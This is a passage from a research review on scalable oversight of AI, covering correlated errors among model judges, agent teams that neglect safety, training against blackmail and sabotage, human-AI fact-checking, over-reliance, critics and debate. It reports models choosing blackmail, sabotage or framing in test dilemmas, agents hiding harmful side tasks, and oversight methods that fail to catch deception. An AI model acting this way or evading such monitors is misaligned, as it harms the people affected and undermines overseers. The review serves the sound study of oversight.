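independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, although nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The panel did no better than its best member, apart from a 0.2-point lead on one dataset that was within the noise.

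On the same measure, people scored between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison favours them because the "correct" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. A mistake shared by most people would therefore have counted as correct, which makes the scores weaker evidence for including people than they seem.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of a much weaker open-weight model and a leading model correlated at only 0.07.

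Adding five of these weak models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the accuracy of a majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and the three best models scored 93.3% without the others. A toxicologist's mistakes could likewise be usefully different from the leading models' mistakes but too frequent for a simple vote to benefit. A better way of choosing between the answers might still make use of the difference.

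Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can check reasoning better than models trained to score each step. On 198 science problems, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer in about four genuine cases, each because the models shared a convention or rule of thumb. Missing 2% of problems this way might be tolerable in testing, but training could reinforce those wrong answers.

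The correlations come from mostly short questions with known answers. They do not show how often models would miss the same concealed plan, or whether a toxicologist would miss it too.

### Teams that are less safe than their members

A team can also go wrong when none of its members has a serious fault. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to one AI agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting the first goal would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, so the result showed which goal the agents put first.

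Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, who each wrote one part of the program. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's program caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was three points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A developer could not have predicted a model's result on either job from how it behaved alone or from its result on the other job.

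On the sepsis job, the researchers traced most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem for others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all the models, single agents caught about 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for testing, noticing and attempting a fix reduced the difference to about four points. A Claude model had identified these behaviours from the transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it knew how each run ended, which may have influenced it. The explanation held up less well for the recommender.

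Some obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's code made little difference, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models on the sepsis job. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the finished program, let it change any part of the program, and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. This brought teams close to the single agent's results in nearly every case. A similar arrangement also worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical clients.

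The toxicologist's team divides its work similarly. A copy that checks quotations has done its job if the quotation is accurate, even if the study behind it is worthless. The toxicologist is the natural person to take responsibility for the whole verdict. But the safety lead in these experiments could inspect and change the entire program, whereas a toxicologist who reads only forty of three hundred claims has authority over the verdict without having seen most of the claims. The teams all used Claude models, and they were building things rather than judging another model's work, so the remedy remains untested for oversight.

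Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a related problem among agents that served different people and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four settings, a single agent acting for everyone achieved better results for the group than separate agents did. With the shared budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible outcome, compared with 64% for the single agent. Appointing a team lead helped the teams do better.

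The clinic setting is the most relevant to oversight, because it distinguishes whether agents have information from whether they use it. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team sometimes failed to book the patient in time. In 80% of these failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Clearer instructions, including one to act on information that arrived through another caller, raised the team's success rate across all cases from 70.5% to 95.3%, higher than the single agent's rate. The toxicologist's team could fail in the same way if one copy found a retraction and nobody acted on it.

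### From good examples to a well-behaved model

The premise that verdicts can be turned into an aligned model is easier to test without people, because researchers can supply good training examples and see what the model learns. Anthropic's attempts to fix harmful behaviour in Claude 4 provide such a test. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

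The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas, but the rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the action, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of examples with explanations reduced it to about 1%.

However, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the model's results on a separate automated audit covering other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

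A much smaller set of examples generalized better. In each one, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so only the user could be tempted to misbehave. Training on these examples matched the best results on the original test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on the audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also improved behavior in situations the documents did not describe. In one experiment, it cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

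So correct verdicts are not enough for a hybrid. Marking the reasons as well as the conclusions, or training on different kinds of task, might help, but the team would need a separate audit to find out.

Claude wrote most of the advice examples. It drafted a dilemma, improved it, answered it, and then reread the answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this last step, the trained model's rate of harmful behaviour was 19% instead of 1%. A model given more time and a written standard can thus produce better examples than its first attempts, and training on them can improve it, much as amplification predicts. People wrote the standard and designed the procedure, but the model applied them to each example. A model with a reason to weaken its successor's training could have used the rewriting step to do so.

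## Experiments that combine human and AI judgements

Rishub Jain led or co-led three linked studies that tested whether a person adds anything to an AI's judgement. People and models judged the same items, and the studies compared each with the combination. The combination did better than either alone on fact-checking, but gained little or nothing on wider sets of tasks. Some kinds of AI help also made people worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

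### Checking one sentence at a time

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers voted on each sentence to set the reference answer.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If 30 of 40 valid runs called a sentence accurate, its confidence was 75%.

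The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 human judges, recruited from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, were individually right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were right on 80.6% of sentences. The hybrid used the AI's verdict wherever the AI's confidence was above 62% and the human majority for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the AI scored 60.5% and people scored 71.3%, so the combination reached 89.3% overall.

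This 1.6-point gain amounts to about 30 sentences. It is small, but it is the kind of gain the first premise requires, and it came from people who were clearly worse than the AI overall. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may exaggerate the result. However, the hybrid also beat the AI at a range of other thresholds.

### What to show the person

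Next, the researchers asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. The answer was not obvious, because the AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was helping. They ran ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
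|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Quotations and reasoning | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Higher (86%) | Lower |
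| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Higher (84%) | Lower |
| Two outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the search results with quotations significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but overall accuracy was only 69.8%. That implies people who saw the reasoning and verdict were right on roughly 45% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.5% without help.

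This is over-reliance, and it happened despite an offer of an extra hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy and on-screen warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. People did not over-rely on the two opposing outputs, perhaps because they ignored them. These outputs contained twice as much text as any other display, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

Quotations may help even when the AI's verdict is wrong, because an AI can find the right passage and misread it. A toxicologist who sees only the passage can then read it correctly, while one who also sees the AI's interpretation may adopt the mistake. The AI's selection of passages can still mislead the toxicologist, for example if it omits an unfavourable study.

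To see what this help added to the combination, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Majority voting raised human accuracy on the 280 sentences to 84.5%, and accuracy on the full set rose to 91.3%.

### The effect of practice

The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% is slightly unfair to the people who worked without help, because they were new to the task. The researchers opened the later round to everyone who had taken part before, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

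A further round of experiments suggests that it did. By then, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Combining the AI with these practised people gave 90.3% accuracy when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations, a difference well within the noise. Seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

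The gain from combining judgements therefore held up better than the gain from assistance. When practised people worked without assistance, combining their judgements with the AI's still beat the AI alone by 2.6 points. Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target", and here the people improved while the AI stayed the same. In practice the AI will usually improve faster than the people, which would have the opposite effect.

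### A wider range of tasks

Xu and colleagues tried to repeat the result with a newer model and many more kinds of question. Their 1,886 items came from nine datasets covering specialist knowledge, web searches, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times, and three to five people from Prolific answered it too. They dropped one dataset because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of it, which left people almost nothing to correct. They used 40% of the remaining items to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, then tested the calibration and thresholds on the other 952.

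On those 952 items, the AI scored 68.9%, the human majority 49.9% and the best combination 69.3%, a gain of about four items over the AI alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size would detect a gain that small only about 5% of the time.

People were right where the AI was wrong on 85 items, or 8.9% of the total, so a perfect selector would have scored 77.8%. But the actual selector passed only nine of those items to people. On the other 76, the AI's average confidence was 70%, even after calibration. Choosing the threshold that worked best on the test items themselves raised accuracy only to 69.5%.

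Asking people about the items on which the AI was least confident did not solve the problem, because individual people were right on only 28.4% of the 122 such items in the test set, while the AI was right on 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, people had been much more accurate than the AI on such items. Questions on which the AI has low confidence are hard for the AI, but they may be just as hard for people.

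The researchers tried two kinds of help on these items. One, top-2 assistance, showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's. It rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI had answered correctly, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on the others, an increase that could have been due to chance.

Xu and colleagues describe this as over-reliance. The evidence is weaker than in the fact-checking study, because people did not do worse overall on the AI's errors. But on 15 of the full set of 191 low-confidence items, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, although the majority without help had been right. Several of these items involved judging humour or working through long logical expressions. On 24 other items, the suggestions led the majority to a right answer that the majority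 without help had missed, often by pointing to the relevant part of a long story.

### When splitting up a question loses it

The other kind of help, subtask delegation, resembles the question-splitting in Christiano's amplification scheme. GPT-5-mini divided each item into about nine subtasks, answered them and gave a confidence for each answer. A person answered the subtasks on which GPT-5-mini's confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of them. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

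This worked when a question consisted of separate parts. On 20 questions that required several web searches, the majority's accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, compared with 30% for the AI alone. On 12 graduate-level science questions, the majority's correct answers fell from six to one. Those questions usually required considering several constraints at once, and GPT-5-mini sometimes answered every subtask confidently and still reached the wrong conclusion.

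The results were worst for deception. The 17 test items came from three datasets. In one, an AI tutor secretly tries to make a user click a suspicious link, run some code or find an email address. In another, an AI agent does its assigned work while also carrying out a harmful task. In the third, an assistant may be arguing for a false answer. The task was to judge whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. The majority answer from people without help was right on nine items, the AI alone was right on 14, and subtask delegation was right on none. The paper's introduction describes this as a gain of zero points, but its detailed results show a large loss.

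This happened because the subtasks left out the original question. Given a conversation in which a tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link, GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and deterring cats. Given a transcript of an agent moving money to an unauthorised account, it produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments. It answered all 14 itself, and none was about whether the agent was doing anything suspicious. Scoring zero out of 17 on yes-or-no questions is far worse than guessing, so the combined answers may often not have addressed the question at all.

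A toxicologist's team could make the same mistake. If a copy of the model splits "Can we trust this report?" into questions about doses and species, the toxicologist may answer all of them correctly without asking why the report omits an unfavourable study. People need to see enough of the original material to notice a missing question, which removes some of the benefit of splitting up the work.

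Confidence also failed to show when the AI was wrong about deception. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of measuring GPT-5-mini's confidence on these datasets, and all of them separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as chance. Yet deception items made up a fifth of the test and a third of the cases in which only people were right. On the transcripts of agents with harmful side tasks, a perfect selector would have gained 22 points over the AI, but the real selector gained nothing.

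### Judgements about safety

Shi and colleagues built a larger test, with 3,957 items, from tasks closer to an overseer's work. Judges had to decide, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested reasoning and factual knowledge. In July and August 2026, 416 people gave 35,613 answers. The AI judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash.

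People and models were now close in accuracy. The most common answer among three unaided people was right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a method that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%.

The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they reported whichever selection rule did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, the results averaged 0.3 points below those of the people or the model alone, whichever was better.

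Some small gains don't show up in that average. With all the test items pooled, choosing between Sonnet and the unaided people based on whose answers were more consistent raised accuracy to 67.9%, from 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but choosing perfectly between them would have gained 12 points. The largest clear gain was on web-search questions, where the same rule beat Sonnet by 4.6 points.

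On the household-robot tasks, Sonnet's consistency was a poor guide to whether its answers were right. People scored 84.7% and Sonnet 78.3%, but the selector scored only 79.3%, because Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer in all five of its runs. These unanimous mistakes kept the selector from using 39 human corrections on unsafe tasks. A developer who knew that people were better at these tasks could have used only their answers.

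Shi and colleagues also tried to use the earlier study's findings about where people and the AI each did better. They wrote rules that favoured people for tasks such as simple web searches and spotting social manipulation, and had a language model apply the rules to each question. On average, accuracy was about one point lower than the AI's alone. The rules described where people had done better in one set of tasks, and they did not carry over to another.

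### Help that removes corrections

The researchers redesigned both kinds of help to avoid the earlier problems. People now saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in them. In the new subtask delegation, Gemini had to state the overall question and explain how each subtask related to it. It could also split unresolved subtasks again.

Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with delegation. But these averages conceal a large loss:

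| Help | Human accuracy on the model's errors, without help | With help | Change on items the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Help from Sonnet therefore removed more than two-fifths of the corrections that people would have offered.

People often failed to pick the right answer even when it was listed. On items about deception where the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong and another was right, only 11% of those who chose a listed candidate chose the right one. They could not see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they were not following its ranking. The explanations may have persuaded them, or they may have tended towards the same wrong answers as Sonnet. With delegation, many people had little to do except approve. On questions about local customs, Gemini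 had already filled in 96% of the subtasks.

In one item, an AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips. It tells its manager that it considered the tips but did not act on them directly. The reference answer is that the message is not deceptive, because it discloses the tips, and all three unaided people agreed. The three people in the assisted group saw one argument that the message obscured the real basis for the trade and another that it was a partial disclosure. All three called it deceptive, two with moderate confidence and one with little. Sonnet's confidence was low enough that a selector would have passed this item to people, who would have corrected Sonnet's answer if they had not seen the arguments.

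The comparison between people with and without help is observational. The researchers collected each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. The groups also differed in size on the household-robot tasks, which only 11 people judged without help, compared with 43 who used delegation.

However, a general difference in skill would not easily explain the pattern. Less able people should have done worse on all the items, but the assisted groups did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. We would expect this if the help pulled people towards the model's answers, and it matches what happened in the fact-checking study.

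Changes in overall accuracy deserve more caution. The researchers' software at first discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers about local customs because of formatting, but almost none from the delegation group. Before they fixed this error, it accounted for most of delegation's apparent benefit on that dataset. Both assistants also lacked web search, which the models answering alone could use on some tasks. This may be why candidate answers reduced human accuracy on web-search questions by 26 points.

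### How much human and model errors overlap

Shi and colleagues have the most direct evidence on whether people and models make different mistakes. Sonnet and the unaided people were both wrong on 22% of items, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, would have scored 78% to 79% with people and one of the models, but only 75% with the two models.

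The people were less accurate overall than either model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Choosing a partner for Sonnet by accuracy alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a cited range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that groups mixing people and models beat groups of only people or only models. Their groups had 2 to 16 members.

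But overlap can also be low because people are guessing, not because they have knowledge the model lacks. About half of the items in the safety study offered only two answers. On these, a coin toss would be right on half of the AI's errors, and its mistakes would be unrelated to the AI's. Judged with a perfect selector, the coin would look like an excellent partner. Some of the 12.7% of items on which only people were right must also be lucky guesses, which no real selector could identify.

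Wrong labels can have the same effect. The researchers required at least 90% label accuracy in each dataset, so some labels were probably wrong. If the AI is right and the label is wrong, anyone who disagrees with the AI may seem to have corrected it. The insider-trading message is arguably such a case. In another transcript, which the researchers decided not to use as an example, the agent's behaviour was labelled innocent, but the agent had leaked data, as the AI had judged.

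Some of the disagreements between people and Sonnet were systematic. On household-robot tasks with precise instructions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused only one that people accepted. Part of people's advantage therefore came from greater caution. A developer might get some of the same benefit without human judgements by instructing Sonnet to refuse more often.

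### Why the gain did not carry over

The most important difference is probably how well the AI's confidence identified the items where people did better. Jain and colleagues ran their AI 50 times on each sentence, and each run could make its own searches. When the runs disagreed, the evidence was often unclear or easy to misread, and people with a web browser could do better. People did worse than GPT-5-mini on the items where its confidence was low. In the safety study, the result depended on the task. When Sonnet's five runs were split, people won 33 disagreements about local customs and lost 17, but on reasoning questions they won 11 and lost 17.

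The benefit of adding people also depends on the kind of task. Checking a factual sentence usually means finding a source, and an ordinary person can recognise a good source without knowing the subject. Web-search questions also produced a gain in both of the later studies. On these questions, GPT-5-mini scored 86.7% by itself and 88.3% in combination with people. In the safety study, people improved on Sonnet's answers to such questions but not clearly on Gemini's. Neither study showed a comparable gain on deception.

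The gap in ability between people and AI explains only some of the results. The human majority was seven points behind the AI in the fact-checking study, 19 points behind GPT-5-mini and three behind Sonnet. So people may have been too inaccurate to help GPT-5-mini much, but they were accurate enough to help Sonnet. GPT-5-mini also did not share an unusual number of errors with people. The counts that Xu and colleagues published give an error correlation of about 0.28, which is lower than in the safety study.

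The participants also differed in experience. Those checking facts did the same task repeatedly, and many returned for later rounds. In the study with GPT-5-mini, people answered about 18 items each, on logic puzzles, long stories and graduate-level science. They could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them entirely, so some of their "unassisted" answers may have reflected an AI's opinion.

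The models also differed. The fact-checking AI was trained for its task, while the later studies used general-purpose models. Because these differences occurred together, we cannot tell from these studies how much each one mattered.

Showing people evidence without an opinion had worked best, but neither of the later studies tested it. Candidate answers and partly completed subtasks both show people the model's conclusions. Shi and colleagues recommend testing evidence-only help on answers the model gets confidently wrong. In the last round of the fact-checking study, people with this help rated every sentence, including those the AI was confident about. The human-AI combination still did best when it kept the AI's verdict wherever the AI's confidence was above 70%.

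### Experts and stronger models

All three studies relied on paid online workers. Experts would presumably get more of the hard science questions right, and might spot misleading evidence that laypeople would accept. In *DeepFact*, specialists who reviewed an AI's evidence in their own fields did somewhat better than they or the AI did alone, though the many planted errors make that result harder to interpret.

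Experiments with doctors have had mixed results. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found that combining physicians' diagnoses with those of language models gave the most accurate results on written cases. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who worked with an AI scored 82% to 85% and those using ordinary resources scored 75%, but the AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant, but the trial gives no evidence that the assisted clinicians did better.

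*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier and even less encouraging trial, from 2024, in which 50 physicians received either a language model and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Experts do not necessarily know when to accept an AI's answer.

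The models in the three main studies are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. Better models leave fewer errors to correct, and on some tasks few remain already. Shi and colleagues used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They excluded a test of finding back doors in programs because the model already scored 95.8%, and near-ceiling scores were the most common reason for excluding a dataset. The 12.7% opportunity therefore applies to tasks on which the models still struggled, not to oversight work in general.

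*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found, as Goel and colleagues did, that more accurate models share more of their mistakes. If that trend continues, adding a second model will help less and less, which might strengthen the case for adding a person instead. But fact-checking was the only task in these studies where the confidence measures reliably showed when to prefer the person's judgement.

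Finding out whether people still help will also become harder. Each study needed items with trustworthy answers, and Jain and colleagues expect such answers to become scarce as models approach or pass the experts who supply them. When an expert and a model disagree about a toxicology report and nobody else is qualified to settle it, researchers cannot tell which one is right.

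## Experiments that give a human judge an AI helper

Researchers can study judges who lack expertise by choosing questions that other people can answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design, called sandwiching, in 2021. The model is better at a task than the participants but worse than a group of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results only at the end. For example, accountants could question a model about the pesticide report, and toxicologists could then mark the accountants' verdicts. The accountants are in the position that toxicologists would be in with a model better at toxicology than any of them, except that someone can still find the accountants' mistakes.

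### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), using existing answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered exam questions on specialist subjects. Five others answered questions about short stories, with five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an early Anthropic model and another 100 alone.

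| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, voting | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pairs beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks. But the researchers had excluded one person from each group for doing better alone than the model did, and those people might have gained nothing from its help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question. Nobody could give that feedback to someone overseeing a model that knew more than any expert. Even with the feedback, when the four people's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

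Participants said they cross-examined the model by asking for separate facts before mentioning the question, asking whether each option was true or false, and clearing the conversation between attempts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a simpler strategy of answering what you know and accepting the model's answer to everything else. This strategy can make the pair more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never notices when the model is wrong, but the advantage shrinks as models learn what people know. The strategy doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, where people could search the text for the model's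 quotations.

### A helper that is usually right

To remove that advantage, Recchia and colleagues chose questions about medicine, law and the constructed language Lojban, which few participants knew much about. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and could then change their answers. Participants knew the model was usually right. Its first answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

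People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting GPT-3.5's first answer every time would have scored 75%. In the published counts, the model's first answer was wrong 192 times, and people got 72 of those questions right. It was right 576 times, and people got roughly 100 of those wrong. Only about 40% of their departures from its first answer were improvements, and they needed more than half to beat the model. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation, so the person didn't have to overrule it.

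Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, the participants who read the arguments did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong.

In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the listed questions were likely to help.

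The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they confirmed a claim behind it. A toxicologist who checks twenty of a report's citations and finds them accurate might likewise come to trust the report even if the twenty-first is wrong.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI output. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. GPT-4's answers may have helped the weakest participants and held back the strongest, which would be a disadvantage for a developer who can choose its overseers. But ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers recruited them separately. The researchers also trained a newer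 model, GPT-4o, on records of how the two best participants had worked, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the question.

### Critics that look for bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave the helper a narrower task. They trained CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, to comment on faults in code that ChatGPT had written. To get errors they knew about, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The programmers also had to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The same programmers then rated critiques of the altered code without being told who or what had written each one.

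CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. But CriticGPT also reported trivial or imaginary problems much more often than they did.

The researchers then had reviewers start from CriticGPT's comments and edit them. They tested these pairs on bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's code. The pairs wrote much more complete critiques than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than people alone. A developer could also reduce false alarms by making CriticGPT write shorter critiques, but it would then miss more bugs. The pairs balanced completeness and false alarms better than the AI critics did at any setting.

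The pair therefore beat the critic by removing bad complaints rather than by finding faults it had missed. Reviewers commonly deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. This filtering helps when the critic makes honest mistakes, but it offers little protection if the critic shares a blind spot with the model it reviews or deliberately leaves out a fault.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people who reread the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted its critiques too readily.

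*EduPanel* (2026) later measured how well people notice an AI judge's errors. Experts checked the AI's assessments of teaching videos, and some of these assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those where it missed something. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

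People could also judge critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped human evaluators, possibly because people find it easier to compare assessments than to make one from scratch. The evaluators would still depend on a critic to raise the important point.

### Debates about a hidden text

In debate, each AI has a reason to raise the points its opponent leaves out. The debate theorems assume that the judge can settle the small question that remains, and experiments can test whether real people do. Early results were discouraging. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about stories they could not read in full.

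Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, obtained better results with longer, interactive debates. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, and each defended a different answer to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debating team, standing in for future AI systems. The judge could question them and decided when to stop. If $p$ was the final probability that the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ the number of extra rounds, the judge scored

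$$\log_2 p - 0.05t.$$

Another round was therefore worthwhile only if the judge expected it to raise $p$ by about 3.5%, from 80% to nearly 83% for example.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and in 74% of cases with a single adviser, whom the researchers assigned to the wrong answer half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate and a single adviser gave similar results.

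The judges' mistakes suggested that debate might work better with more skilled debaters. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52% of the errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser could obscure it better. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 with AI debaters and advisers. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while stronger single advisers made them less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

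The benefit of debate depends heavily on hiding the text from the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and found that, when the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from passing information to the judge. Getting information this way is still useful to a toxicologist who has no time to read every study, if the quotations are genuine and include the passages that matter.

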